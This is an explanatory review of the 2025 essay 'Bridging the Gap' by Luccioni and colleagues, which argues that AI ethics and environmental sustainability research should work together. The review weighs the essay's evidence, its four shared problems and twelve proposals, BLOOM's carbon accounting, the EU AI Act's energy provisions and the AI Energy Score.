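# Sasha Luccioni and colleagues on joining AI ethics and environmental sustainability research

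## The essay, its authors and the two fields it addresses

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) ethics study how AI systems affect people, including whether a system is biased, who is responsible for its mistakes, what happens to private data, and who gets the benefits and the harms. The machines that run AI also consume electricity and raw materials, and other researchers measure the energy used and the greenhouse gases that result. In *Bridging the Gap*, an essay posted on the preprint server arXiv on 1 April 2025, Luccioni, Pistilli and two colleagues ask the two groups to work together. They argue that each group gets an incomplete picture without the other.

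Luccioni and colleagues base their argument on a review of published work, with no experiments or new data. The essay opens with definitions and a survey of ethical principles, research practice and regulation. It then discusses four issues that they find in both fields: generalizability (whether a system still works outside the setting its training data came from), evaluation, transparency and power. For each issue, they make one recommendation about principles, one about research and one about regulation, twelve in all. The strength of their case depends on how well they selected and interpreted other people's findings.

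### Four authors from two organisations

Alexandra Sasha Luccioni, the first author, measures the carbon footprint of AI, which is the greenhouse gases it causes, expressed as an equivalent mass of carbon dioxide. She studied BLOOM, a large language model (a system that learns from text to predict words), using life cycle assessment, which adds up the impacts of making the hardware, training the model and running it. She joined Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, in 2019. She is also a founding member of Climate Change AI, an organisation that promotes machine learning as a tool against climate change, according to her OECD profile, *Sasha Luccioni*.

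Luccioni worked at Hugging Face, a company that runs an open platform for sharing AI models and datasets, when the essay came out. She has since left, and in May 2026 she and Boris Gamazaychikov, formerly head of AI sustainability at the software company Salesforce, launched the Sustainable AI Group, as Goldman (2026) reported in *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that*. Luccioni is its chief scientific officer. Mila (2026), which has partnered with the firm, describes it as a research and advisory business that helps companies measure, compare and act on the environmental impacts of AI, with purchasing guidelines and tools such as the AI Energy Score. That description doesn't mention bias or fairness, so her new job lies mostly within sustainability, one of the two fields she had wanted to bring together.

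Giada Pistilli is a philosopher with a doctorate from Sorbonne University. She is Principal Ethicist at Hugging Face, where she also oversees the platform's content moderation policy, according to Tech Policy Press' *Giada Pistilli*. Her earlier work most relevant to the essay is on the ethical charter of BigScience, the open project whose volunteers built BLOOM. In *Stronger Together*, Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023) use the charter to show how ethics, law and computer science depend on one another. A charter states values but is hard to enforce by itself. A licence can forbid particular uses, but its drafters need to know what the model can do and where it fails. They can learn this from the model card, a short document that developers publish with a model to state its uses, limits and sometimes its emissions.

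The 2025 essay applies the same reasoning to a different set of fields. Pistilli and colleagues had already touched on the environment, remarking that AI developers had almost no agreed norms for how much computing to use or how large a carbon footprint to accept.

Raesetje Sefala and Nyalleng Moorosi were researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) when they wrote the essay. Moorosi was one of the first employees of Google's research lab in Africa and is a founding member of the Deep Learning Indaba, a large association of African machine-learning practitioners. She studies how to build models around populations that others regard as peripheral, according to DAIR's *Nyalleng Moorosi*.

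Both took part in a project that shows what this involves. For *Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid*, Sefala, Gebru and colleagues (2021) assembled 6,768 satellite images of South Africa from 2006 to 2017, so that researchers could trace how much apartheid's segregated neighbourhoods have changed. Most existing datasets of this type depicted rich countries. The South African government's own land-use data put townships and much wealthier suburbs into a single class, "formal residential areas", which hid the difference the team wanted to study. The team therefore recruited ten graduate students, born and raised across the country's nine provinces, who went through 1,655 places and marked the townships, often asking relatives or residents to check. The team labelled a place a township if three students agreed.

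The accuracy of an early model in the project was also misleading. The model classified 61% of pixels correctly but scored 0.015 on a measure that corrects for chance, where zero means no better than guessing. Farmland made up 57% of the pixels in the training data, so a model could be fairly accurate while learning very little about neighbourhoods. Sefala and Moorosi had therefore met two of the essay's four issues, generalizability and evaluation, in their own work.

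### What the authors mean by ethics and sustainability

Luccioni and colleagues begin their account of AI ethics with Aristotle, for whom ethics guides action towards the highest human good. They give no short definition of AI ethics, and describe the present field as lacking consensus and often borrowing from Western moral theories. Each theory is hard to apply to AI. Utilitarians have to quantify utility, egalitarians have to determine who is worse off, and virtue ethicists have to deal with cultures that disagree about the virtues.

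Much of the practical work in AI ethics consists of bias tests and audits. In an audit, an AI system's maker or an outsider checks the system against stated criteria. Researchers present this work at two conferences in particular, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Luccioni and colleagues took their four issues from critical AI scholarship, which studies power, labour, inequality and the use of physical resources in AI, as well as technical performance.

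Luccioni and colleagues give two definitions of sustainability, both from 1987. The Brundtland Report, produced by a United Nations commission, defined sustainable development as development that "meets the needs of the present" and leaves future generations able to meet theirs. In their reading, the economist Edward Barbier argued in *The Concept of Sustainable Economic Development* that development is sustainable only where environmental stewardship, social equity and economic viability, the three pillars of sustainability, exist together.

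The origin of the three pillars is less certain than the essay suggests. In *Three pillars of sustainability*, Purvis, Mao and Robinson (2018) searched the early literature and found no single source. Barbier seems to have been the first to draw the familiar diagram of three overlapping circles, but he had developing countries in mind, and the idea appears to be older than his article. Purvis and colleagues trace the idea to a long dispute about economic growth. Critics in the 1970s blamed growth for ecological damage and persistent poverty, whereas the Brundtland commission presented cleaner and fairer growth as the remedy.

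Purvis and colleagues found no rigorous theoretical account of the pillars of sustainability, and they think this makes the concept hard to put into practice. The same difficulty arises in AI, where knowing that equity and the environment both matter gives a developer little help in choosing between a fairer model and a less polluting one.

Luccioni and colleagues point out that AI researchers mostly use "sustainability" to refer to the environment alone. Aimee van Wynsberghe proposed the term Sustainable AI in 2021 to cover both using AI for environmental ends and reducing AI's own environmental impact. Schwartz and colleagues had proposed a narrower term, Green AI, in 2020 for AI research that considers energy use and emissions alongside accuracy. Workshops on these subjects include SustaiNLP, the International Sustainable AI Workshop and Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning.

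More efficient models do not always lower emissions, because of the rebound effect. When a technology becomes more efficient, people may use it more, which cancels part or all of the saving. Luccioni and colleagues give the example of AI that improves aircraft design. More efficient planes can make tickets cheaper, which can lead to more flying. If total use of the resource rises, the effect is called Jevons paradox.

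Luccioni and colleagues want to bring the social and economic pillars back into Sustainable AI. Much of their argument depends on this definition. Once sustainability includes social equity, it already covers much of AI ethics, so part of the gap they describe comes from using the word "sustainability" narrowly. The rest of the gap would have to appear in what researchers study and publish.

### Earlier attempts to connect them

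Luccioni had raised the issue more than five years earlier in *On the Morality of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an article she wrote with Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila. They urged people who build machine-learning systems to ask who would benefit or suffer from their work. They also briefly asked how to resolve a conflict between fairness and sustainability. To make a system work equally well for every demographic group, developers may have to train it longer and on more data, and the extra computing may cause more emissions.

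Luccioni and Bengio left that question open. In the rest of the article they largely kept the two subjects apart, listing bias among the ethical concerns and climate change among the good causes that AI could serve. Their example is still awkward for the 2025 essay's claim that ethics and sustainability go "hand-in-glove", because in that example a gain for one is a loss for the other.

Luccioni and colleagues name *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) as the main exception to the general separation between the two fields. The paper traces environmental and social harms to a common cause, the growing size of language models. BERT, which it dates to 2019, had 340 million parameters, the numbers that developers adjust through training. Switch-C, from 2021, had about 1.6 trillion. Bigger models take more energy to train. Developers also train them on more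 text, and collect so much of it from the internet that they can no longer tell what is in it, so the models pick up stereotypes and abusive language.

Bender and colleagues add that the people harmed are often not the people who benefit. They ask whether it is fair for residents of the Maldives, which are likely to be under water by 2100, or of flooded parts of Sudan to bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody is building similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. Luccioni and colleagues open their discussion of the four issues with this passage.

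The 2021 paper also reveals an error in the essay. Luccioni and colleagues write, citing a 2019 study by Strubell and colleagues, that training BERT caused 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide emissions. That is more than fifty people emit in a year at the world average of about 5 tonnes each. But according to Bender and colleagues, those emissions came from training another model, for which Strubell and colleagues used neural architecture search, a procedure in which a computer tries out many possible designs. The estimate for a single training run of the basic version of BERT was about the energy of one flight across America. The error does not affect the argument for joint research, but it greatly overstates the emissions from an ordinary training run of that period.

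BigScience was an attempt to address both concerns in one project. Hugging Face started it in January 2021 with two French public computing bodies, and the participants trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Ilić and colleagues, 2022), which Luccioni and Pistilli co-wrote, reports more than 1,000 participants from 60 countries in 30 working groups. Members wrote the ethical charter by consensus, and anyone who disagreed with one of its values had the right to object. In the charter, they call their responsibility "both social and environmental" and commit to developing tools to monitor and lower the carbon footprint and energy consumption of what they make. They also tested BLOOM for bias, wrote a detailed model card, and released the model under a licence that rules out certain harmful uses.

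Luccioni and colleagues describe BigScience as one of the few projects that both set up ethical governance and documented emissions. But the two efforts were largely separate. Luccioni and colleagues concede that the carbon accounting for BLOOM left out social effects, such as growing inequality within AI research when a model needs more computing than most researchers can get.

Their two most prominent examples come from people close to them. Timnit Gebru, joint first author of the 2021 paper, has worked with Sefala and Moorosi, and Luccioni and Pistilli both took part in BigScience. Such work may really be rare, or the authors may know their own colleagues' work best.

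Luccioni and colleagues argue that researchers should study the ethical and environmental effects of AI together, and that developers and regulators should also weigh them together. They regard the two as interdependent, so anyone who examines only one is likely to miss important consequences for people or the environment.

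## Whether the two fields really work apart

Luccioni and colleagues write that conversations about AI ethics and sustainability have taken place "in different venues and by different sets of stakeholders", apart from *Stochastic Parrots* and "a precious few others". They look for this separation in organisations' published principles, in research, and in law, citing examples from each but never counting how many works deal with both subjects. Other researchers have since counted some of these works, and several of the essay's own sources describe a more complicated situation than the essay does.

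### Ethical principles

In the late 2010s, companies, governments and charities published dozens of guidelines for ethical AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 of them and sorted their contents under eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents and justice or fairness in 68. Sustainability appeared in 14, ahead of only dignity (13) and solidarity (6).

Even the count of 14 overstates environmental concern, because Jobin and colleagues also used "sustainability" for other goals, including fairer societies, peace, and data insights that stay valid over time. They cite only one guideline for the specific demand that developers make AI more energy-efficient and shrink its ecological footprint. They called the neglect of sustainability "particularly problematic" because AI needs so much computing and therefore so much energy.

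Luccioni and colleagues don't use this count, though it would have been their best number on principles. They cite the review for "very limited convergence" among the guidelines, but Jobin and colleagues reported something closer to the opposite. They found convergence on five principles, each of which appeared in more than half of the documents, although the organisations disagreed about what the principles meant and how to apply them.

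The guidelines also date from 2019 or earlier. Strubell and colleagues published what Luccioni and colleagues call the first formal research on the environmental impact of training AI models only that year, so ethics committees had little to cite. Luccioni and colleagues accept this as one explanation for the silence. They also attribute it to the Western ethical traditions behind most of the guidelines, which put human beings above other living things. They name a later exception, the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics in which UNESCO asked for technologies to be judged partly on their environmental effects.

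Work on AI's environmental impact also neglects ethics. Salesforce and the Green Software Foundation, an industry group, have published environmental principles for AI. Luccioni and colleagues note that these cover energy efficiency but leave out rebound effects, transparency and the question of who can afford the computing.

### Machine-learning papers

For evidence about research, the essay relies mainly on *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), by Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues. They read the 100 most cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They went through each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence, noting every quality that the writers presented as desirable in their work. They found 59 values, of which performance was the most common, appearing in 96% of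 papers. Luccioni and colleagues point out that none of the 59 was explicitly about environmental sustainability.

This is true of the final list, but Birhane and colleagues first recorded "energy efficiency" as a separate value. They then merged it with speed, low cost, reduced training time and a few others into a broader value, efficiency.

The merger hides less than it might seem to, because the machine-learning scientists rarely wanted efficiency for the sake of the environment. Birhane and colleagues found that researchers valued efficiency in 84% of the papers, but valued needing few resources in only 15% of those. Most often, they valued an efficient method because it allowed a bigger model or dataset on the same hardware. None of the papers gave evidence that efficiency lowers carbon emissions.

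The study is weaker evidence for a gap between ethics and sustainability research. It sampled 100 mainstream machine-learning papers, which belong to neither field. Of these, 98 mentioned no possible negative effect of the work, and none mentioned justice or autonomy. Birhane and colleagues therefore showed that influential machine-learning scientists ignored ethics as well as the environment. That may be a good reason for ethicists and environmental researchers to work together, but it doesn't show whether they ignore each other.

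Luccioni and colleagues criticize Green AI more directly, saying that this research has "failed to take ethical considerations into account". Their two examples are targeted advertising, which can raise consumption, and the use of AI to extract oil and gas. Both are mainly examples of environmental damage, though, so they show that the research is too narrow even as environmental research. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) makes a similar complaint about a split within sustainability research, in which one camp studies the footprint of AI systems, another promotes environmental uses of AI, and few people ask how most ordinary AI applications affect the environment.

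The claim about separate venues is too strong. *Stochastic Parrots* appeared at FAccT, one of the two ethics conferences that the essay names. So did a 2022 paper on the carbon intensity of AI in cloud computing by Dodge and colleagues, including Luccioni. But a carbon study at an ethics conference can still be only about carbon, so finding out whether researchers combine the subjects requires reading the papers.

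### What environmental researchers write about ethics

Kudina, van Uffelen and colleagues (2026), in *The ethics in sustainable AI*, did this for research on AI's environmental impact. In March 2024 they searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and got 761 results, of which 742 were in English. Two team members then separately screened titles and abstracts, using software that learns from a reviewer's choices and moves likely matches up the list. The team dropped the many papers that were about using AI for environmental ends. After further reading they had 92 papers on the environmental harm AI itself does, half of them from 2023.

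The team recorded how each paper described the problem, whom it held responsible, what it proposed and which ethical ideas it used. Of the 92 papers, 66 treated the environmental impact as a technical concern, such as a model's electricity use, and 19 treated it as an ethical one. In 57 papers the team found no specific ethical issue beyond AI's harm to the environment.

The other 35 papers, or 38%, did raise an ethical issue, which is more than one would expect from two fields working in isolation. But Kudina and colleagues defined ethical issues loosely. They counted a paper that weighed energy use against a model's accuracy, for example, and most of the 35 discussed trade-offs of this general kind. Only one examined a trade-off between environmental impact and fairness, the problem that Luccioni and Bengio had raised in 2019.

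Explicit ethical reasoning was rarer. Seventeen papers named an ethical principle or concept, and 11 of these invoked justice, equity or fairness. Few of the 11 engaged with any theory of justice. Some listed fairness as part of sustainability without discussing it further.

The papers' authors expected little from ethicists. They assigned responsibility for reducing the damage to developers in 73 papers, and to researchers in AI ethics in only 4. Three papers raised the option of not building an AI system at all.

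Some of the joint work came from outside the humanities. Four papers described AI's environmental impact as an injustice, and two of them were written only by computer scientists. In one, Li and colleagues observed that AI's environmental burden falls much more heavily on some regions than on others. They proposed a way of distributing computing work among data centres that reduces the burden on the worst-affected region. A method like this requires measuring the environmental burden and taking a view on who should bear it, so it is close to what Luccioni and colleagues are asking for.

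The way Kudina and colleagues chose their papers probably makes the gap look wider than it is. They used one database, which may cover philosophy poorly, and they excluded preprints and single-author books, which rules out Kate Crawford's well-known *Atlas of AI* (2021), a book that follows AI's supply chain through mines and workplaces. Their search found 22 papers from philosophy and the social sciences that linked AI with sustainability, but they excluded most of these because they dealt with non-environmental dimensions of sustainability, such as the social one. Luccioni and colleagues want "sustainability" to include those dimensions.

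### What researchers on well-being write about computing

Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026) cover both sides in a much larger review, *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*. They searched three collections of papers for work published from 2010 through 2024. They began with 6,655 records and kept 1,291 studies, 523 on the environment and 768 on human well-being.

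They then asked where in an AI system's life each study located the effects it examined. Computing-related effects come from making and running AI, including its hardware. Application-level effects are the immediate results of using AI for some purpose. Systemic effects are slower and indirect, such as rebound effects and changes in people's habits.

| Where the effects arise | Environmental studies (523) | Well-being studies (768) |
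|---|---|---|
| Computing | about 31% | 1% |
| Application | 58% | 55% |
| Wider system | 11% | 44% |

The most striking figure in the review is the 1%, which amounts to about eight studies. They cover topics such as badly paid data work in poorer countries and communities that live beside mines and data centres. AI's social and environmental harms are hardest to separate in these cases, but researchers on well-being had almost entirely overlooked them.

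The 11% supports the essay's criticism of environmental research. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found no study that explicitly assessed whether AI strengthens high-emission sectors such as fossil fuels, which was one of the essay's two examples. Most environmental studies looked at a particular use of AI, often one intended to be green, which helps explain why 82% of them judged AI's effects positive. The well-being studies were almost evenly divided, with 44% positive and 46% negative.

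The two groups also work differently. Environmental studies are mostly quantitative and cover single applications or firms, while well-being studies are mostly conceptual and cover whole societies. A researcher who wants to combine them has to reconcile, for example, a measurement of one data centre's electricity use with an argument about the concentration of power. That difficulty may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of interest.

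Still, "well-being research" is much wider than AI ethics and includes studies of medical diagnosis, wages, economic growth and human extinction. A doctor who tests whether AI improves diagnosis has no particular reason to write about lithium mines. The review has no separate figure for AI ethics papers, so the share of them that discuss the making of AI could be well above 1%.

It also has no figure for studies that cover both people and the environment. The 523 and the 768 add up to 1,291, so each study went into one group or the other. Luna Carmeno and colleagues describe the research as "siloed", and they know of no earlier review that considered the two literatures together. But their sorting method couldn't have shown how many studies cover both.

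### Work since 2024

Both reviews test the claim as of shortly before the essay appeared, so neither can show whether the gap has closed since. Kudina and colleagues repeated their search while preparing their paper, and the number of results rose from 761 in March 2024 to 1,321 in January 2025 and 2,144 that September. They didn't screen the new results, though, and only about one in eight of the original ones had been relevant. Research on the subject is clearly growing, but it may include no more work on ethics than before.

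Newer examples of joint work include the two reviews themselves and a paper by Luna Carmeno and colleagues, who use their three levels as a common framework for studying effects on people and on the environment. Environmental findings have also reached moral philosophy, at least in the debate about whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) includes "ecological accountability" in its framework for answering that question. It calls a framework "ethically incoherent" if it grants moral standing to digital entities but ignores the environmental destruction needed to keep them running, and cites measurements by Strubell, Luccioni, Dodge and their colleagues in support.

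Luccioni and colleagues said that work connecting the two subjects was rare, so a few papers that connect them don't disprove the claim. To show that such work has become common, someone would have to repeat one of the reviews on papers from 2025 and 2026.

### The law

The essay's claim about law is partly wrong. Luccioni and colleagues write that the European Union's AI Act and similar initiatives in China and Canada contain "no official provisions regarding sustainability". For the AI Act they cite a press release from December 2022, when the member states had just agreed on a negotiating position. The final Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, more than nine months before the essay appeared, contains several environmental provisions.

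One of them is binding on companies. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, providers of general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks, such as large language models) must document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

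Article 40 requires the European Commission to ask standards bodies for reporting and documentation methods that would improve how AI systems use energy and other resources. The request must also cover the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. Under Article 95, the AI Office and the member states must encourage voluntary codes of conduct, which can include commitments to assess and reduce environmental impact. These codes can also cover inclusive design and the protection of vulnerable people, so lawmakers addressed the essay's two subjects together, though only in a voluntary scheme.

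These provisions are weak, because the Act as adopted sets no limit on energy use and doesn't require companies to publish the energy figures they document. Luccioni and colleagues could fairly have said that the Act does far more to protect people's rights than to protect the environment, but not that it had no provisions on sustainability.

Their other two examples were not laws. For China they cite a text marked "v. 1.0" from a group called the Chinese Data Law Alliance. For Canada they cite a government guide to the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which had lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Drafts are poor evidence of how countries regulate AI, though they can show what lawmakers and scholars are considering.

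The essay praises a US policy, memorandum M-24-10, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in March 2024 on how federal agencies should use AI. According to Luccioni and colleagues, it told agencies to consider both environmental impact and bias when they buy AI services. Such a rule could have influenced the market considerably. The federal government bought more than $100 billion of information technology in 2023, according to the White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024), which announced a second memorandum with more detailed guidance on buying AI.

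In April 2025, shortly after the essay came out, OMB under a new administration rescinded M-24-10, the essay's only example of a government policy covering both subjects. The policy had lasted about a year, and Luccioni and colleagues had hoped it would have "wider repercussions". The memorandum that replaced it calls for a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach" and fewer bureaucratic restrictions.

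### Which side neglects the other more

The separation is partial among environmental researchers. Many know that their subject has an ethical side, but few do much with it.

AI ethics research seems to neglect the environment more than sustainability research neglects ethics, judging by the early ethics guidelines and the well-being studies. The comparison is rough, because Kudina and colleagues picked papers that were already about AI's environmental cost, whereas the well-being studies could be about almost anything AI does to people. A fair test would count how many papers in a sample of AI ethics research discuss the environment. Some researchers do treat the environment as part of AI ethics, since a study of 3,555 ethics and safety papers includes environmental inequity among the field's concerns.

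Up to 2024, the essay's claim holds for most environmental research on AI. It probably holds for AI ethics too, though the evidence there is more limited and less direct.

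## Four shared problems and what the authors propose

In shortened form, the twelve proposals that Luccioni and colleagues make are:

| Problem | Principles | Research | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | Draw on non-Western ethics | Study how well models work for different human and non-human populations | Build rules from the bottom up, around local culture, society and geography |
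| Evaluation | Write frameworks that cover ethical and environmental responsibility | Test models against ethical and environmental criteria | Add social and environmental assessments to AI regulation |
| Transparency | Extend transparency to social and environmental matters | Tell people what AI costs the environment and society | Require audits of deployed systems and a minimum set of reported metrics |
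| Power | Write principles that address human and ecological needs | Make "equity-informed trade-offs" | Involve affected communities |

Researchers and regulators could carry out about three of the proposals more or less as written: testing models on more kinds of people and ecosystems, publishing the impacts of AI systems, and requiring audits. Most of the others state an aim without specifying how to reach it. The principles proposed for evaluation and for power are nearly the same.

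### Generalizability

Developers often train an AI model on one large dataset and then use it in many places, assuming the data represent those places well enough. Luccioni and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for people and for nature in much the same way. Face recognition systems fail on people from groups that are rare in the training data, and models trained to monitor wildlife in one ecosystem often do poorly in others.

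The gaps have similar origins. The largest biodiversity datasets come mostly from parts of the Global North and areas near cities and roads. Researchers have tested "global" datasets on wealth in only a few countries. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs used to train image models, misrepresents people as well as insects and fish.

Early-warning systems for floods and wildfires are the essay's clearest example of one gap that harms both people and wildlife. These systems rely on weather radar and ground sensors, which many regions lack because of poor funding, ageing equipment or bad connectivity. When a system works badly in those regions, residents and wildlife are both less protected.

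A team can easily act on the research proposal by testing an existing model separately on each population or ecosystem and publishing the error rates. Luccioni and colleagues also recommend more representative datasets, such as Dollar Street, which pictures household objects in homes around the world, and CropHarvest, which maps farmland. Sefala and Moorosi's township dataset is of this kind, and its hand labelling shows how slow such data is to collect. The essay doesn't discuss who would pay for these datasets.

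In the proposal on principles, an ethical principle is "generalizable" if it makes sense to people in other cultures. This is much harder to test than whether a model generalizes, which anyone can measure by checking that its error rate stays low on new data. Luccioni and colleagues recommend Confucian ethics and Ubuntu, an African tradition that stresses how people depend on one another. They don't give an example of a decision about AI that either tradition would change.

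Their governance proposal has better examples, since the Māori principles they cite already consider effects on nature and on other people together. But a company that sells one model in a hundred countries would face many different local rules, and they offer no way to reconcile them. They also suggest regulating off-the-shelf systems that vendors market as working anywhere. That could become a workable rule if, for instance, vendors had to show test results from the place where a customer would use the system.

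### Evaluation and the case of BLOOM

Public rankings of AI models tend to measure accuracy alone. Luccioni and colleagues want developers to report ethical and environmental results as well. Their main example is BLOOM, whose emissions Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) estimated in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*.

They first calculated emissions from the electricity used in training, which took 1,082,990 hours of work by graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. At 400 watts per chip, that comes to about 433,000 kilowatt-hours. The French grid emitted about 57 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, so the electricity accounted for 24.7 tonnes.

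They then added two sources of emissions that most earlier estimates had left out. Keeping the servers, network and cooling switched on added 14.6 tonnes. BLOOM's share of the emissions from making the equipment, based on how long it used the machines, added another 11.2 tonnes and brought the total to 50.5. Including earlier experiments and smaller models, the whole BigScience project emitted about 124 tonnes.

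The essay's claim that training made up only half of the model's emissions is a little misleading, because that half covers only the electricity the chips drew while computing. The idle power and the hardware also served the training, and the 50.5-tonne total excludes the use of the finished model. To measure emissions from use, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat monitored a copy of BLOOM on rented servers for about 18 days. It answered 230,768 requests in that time and caused about 19 kilograms of emissions a day. At that rate, BLOOM would need more than seven years of use to match the 50.5 tonnes, though a popular chatbot gets far more requests.

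The essay also says that the share from manufacturing GPUs is impossible to estimate. The BLOOM study did estimate it, at 3.64 tonnes, but used a minimum figure from another source because Nvidia, the manufacturer, had not disclosed its own.

BLOOM's emissions were low largely because of where BigScience trained it. OPT, a Meta model of almost the same size, used less electricity (324 megawatt-hours against BLOOM's 433), but that electricity caused 70 tonnes of emissions against BLOOM's 25 because it came from a dirtier grid. A model with a small carbon footprint can still need a lot of computing. BigScience used more than a million GPU-hours on a public supercomputer, which is more than most research groups could get.

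The carbon account also omits bias, which BigScience tested for separately. Luccioni and colleagues give no template for a joint evaluation, but one for BLOOM might list the 50.5 tonnes of emissions and the GPU-hours beside the bias test results and the model's accuracy in each of its 46 human languages. People could then see, for example, whether all that computing produced a usable model for speakers of a less common language.

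A joint evaluation would also have to show who gains and who loses, which a single global score would hide. The essay's example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting more sunlight. Researchers use AI to predict its regional effects, and the amount of reflection that suits the United States could cause drought in West Africa.

For regulators, Luccioni and colleagues propose audits before companies deploy AI in healthcare, education, disaster prediction and climate modelling. They cite environmental impact assessments as a precedent. But they set no limits for bias or energy use, and they don't say what should happen to a system that does well on one and badly on the other.

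The essay mistakenly gives BERT's carbon dioxide emissions as 626,155 pounds, roughly 435 times the correct figure. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated 1,438 pounds, or about 0.65 tonnes, for BERT. Their 626,155-pound estimate was for an architecture search on a translation model.

The number was much too high even for the search. Strubell and colleagues took the published number of training steps and worked out how long they would take on eight ordinary GPUs in an average data centre. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) recalculated the emissions from the actual procedure, hardware and data centre. Most of them worked at Google, which had run the search. After subtracting Google's purchases of clean energy, they estimated about 3.2 tonnes, which was 88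 times lower.

### Transparency

Few developers publish the details that would prevent such mistakes. Luccioni and a colleague, Hernandez-Garcia, asked more than 500 authors of AI papers for the information needed to estimate their models' emissions. They got 95 answers, according to Luccioni and colleagues, and many authors refused, citing privacy or a lack of experimental logs. People who had kept good records were probably more likely to help, so the 95 may not be typical.

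Outsiders can fill the gaps with assumptions, but the results can be far off. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) applies one method to many models and estimates 220 tonnes for BLOOM, compared with published estimates of 50 to 80. The difference comes from assumptions about where BigScience trained the model and how the electricity was generated. For most other models, the method gives results close to the published figures.

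Developers could publish the details with little work. Patterson and colleagues point out that developers already know how long they trained a model and on how many chips. To calculate emissions, they also need the average power per chip, the data centre's energy overhead for uses such as cooling, and the carbon intensity of its electricity. They could put all of this in a model card.

The research proposal on transparency is practical for energy and carbon but much vaguer about social harms. In the essay's example, developers of an AI tool that plans city layouts would publish the energy the tool uses and the emissions that better traffic flow might save. The example includes nothing about residents, such as whose homes a new layout would replace.

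The governance proposal is the closest of the twelve to a draft law. It would require AI systems already in use to undergo audits and report a minimum set of metrics "spanning both bias and ethics". That phrase omits the environment, presumably by mistake, since the essay's text also calls for energy and greenhouse gas figures. A legislator would still have to choose the metrics and decide who checks them. The EU's requirement to document energy use covers a small part of this proposal.

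Some companies have released figures since. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, cites OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours for the average ChatGPT query, and a figure of 0.24 watt-hours for Google's median Gemini text prompt. These figures can't show which service is more efficient, because the first is an average and the second is a median. Fowler, Almatov and Fein (2026), in *Vals Environmental Impacts Report*, still complained that the labs offered "little transparency", and noted that testers had compared language models extensively on accuracy, speed and cost, but not on sustainability.

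### Power and equity

Only a few organisations, mostly in the Global North, can pay for the computers and specialists that large AI models require. Luccioni and colleagues argue that these organisations have too much influence over the field. The researchers see a similar imbalance in climate change, where a few regions cause most emissions and countries that emit very little suffer some of the worst floods and storms.

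AI can add to both inequalities. Mining for rare metals and the disposal of old electronics mainly affect countries in the Global South, while the profits go to technology companies in the North. Companies pay workers badly to label data, and some of these workers live in places where climate change has made farming less viable. Developers of farming AI advertise higher yields but seldom mention the migrant workers the machines may replace.

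Strubell and colleagues had already raised the problem of computing costs in 2019, using the records of a language-processing system that had taken about six months to develop. Renting cloud computers to train it once would have cost $52 to $175, but the 4,789 training jobs for the whole project would have cost $103,000 to $350,000. They warned that such costs would shut out researchers with good ideas but little money, and recommended a government-funded computing service for academics. The essay cites their paper as an example of carbon research that doesn't typically deal with inequality, but fair access to computing is one of the paper's three recommendations.

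Luccioni and colleagues ask developers to make "equity-informed trade-offs". Developers do face choices between fairness and emissions, as Luccioni and Bengio noted in 2019, and there is evidence that saving energy can make models less fair. The essay's two examples are predicting energy on the weak electricity grids of poorer countries and predicting how climate change will affect the spread of disease. Both are good uses of AI, but neither is a trade-off, so they don't help a developer who has to choose between fairness and emissions.

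The proposal to involve affected communities is clearer, although the essay doesn't say whether they could stop a project or only comment on it. Some communities have since acted on their own. Fowler and colleagues report that seven in ten Americans oppose building data centres in their area, and that Minneapolis, Denver and Seattle have temporarily restricted their construction. These cities are in a rich country, so the harms don't divide between North and South as neatly as the essay suggests.

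People who write technical standards have also taken up the issue of access to computing. A 2025 European technical report on environmentally sustainable AI, listed in a French government overview of measuring methods, covers equitable access to computing among other subjects.

### The AI Energy Score

In October 2025 Luccioni and Pistilli returned to the essay in a Hugging Face blog post, *Ethics + Sustainability = Responsible AI*. They narrowed the programme to evaluation and transparency, which they thought most relevant to people who work on open-source AI, and set aside generalizability and power. The post's main practical tool is the AI Energy Score, a public rating of how much energy models use when they answer requests.

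The score covers ten tasks, including text generation, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, the project's team took 1,000 inputs from three existing datasets. They run every model on an Nvidia H100 GPU, one input at a time, and repeat the test ten times. They then report the average energy the GPU uses per 1,000 queries. A company that wants to keep its model secret can run the test on its own machines and upload the logs.

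Each model also gets one to five stars. The team divides the range between the lowest and highest energy use for a task into five equal bands, and models in the lowest band get five stars. The team compares text generators only with models of similar size.

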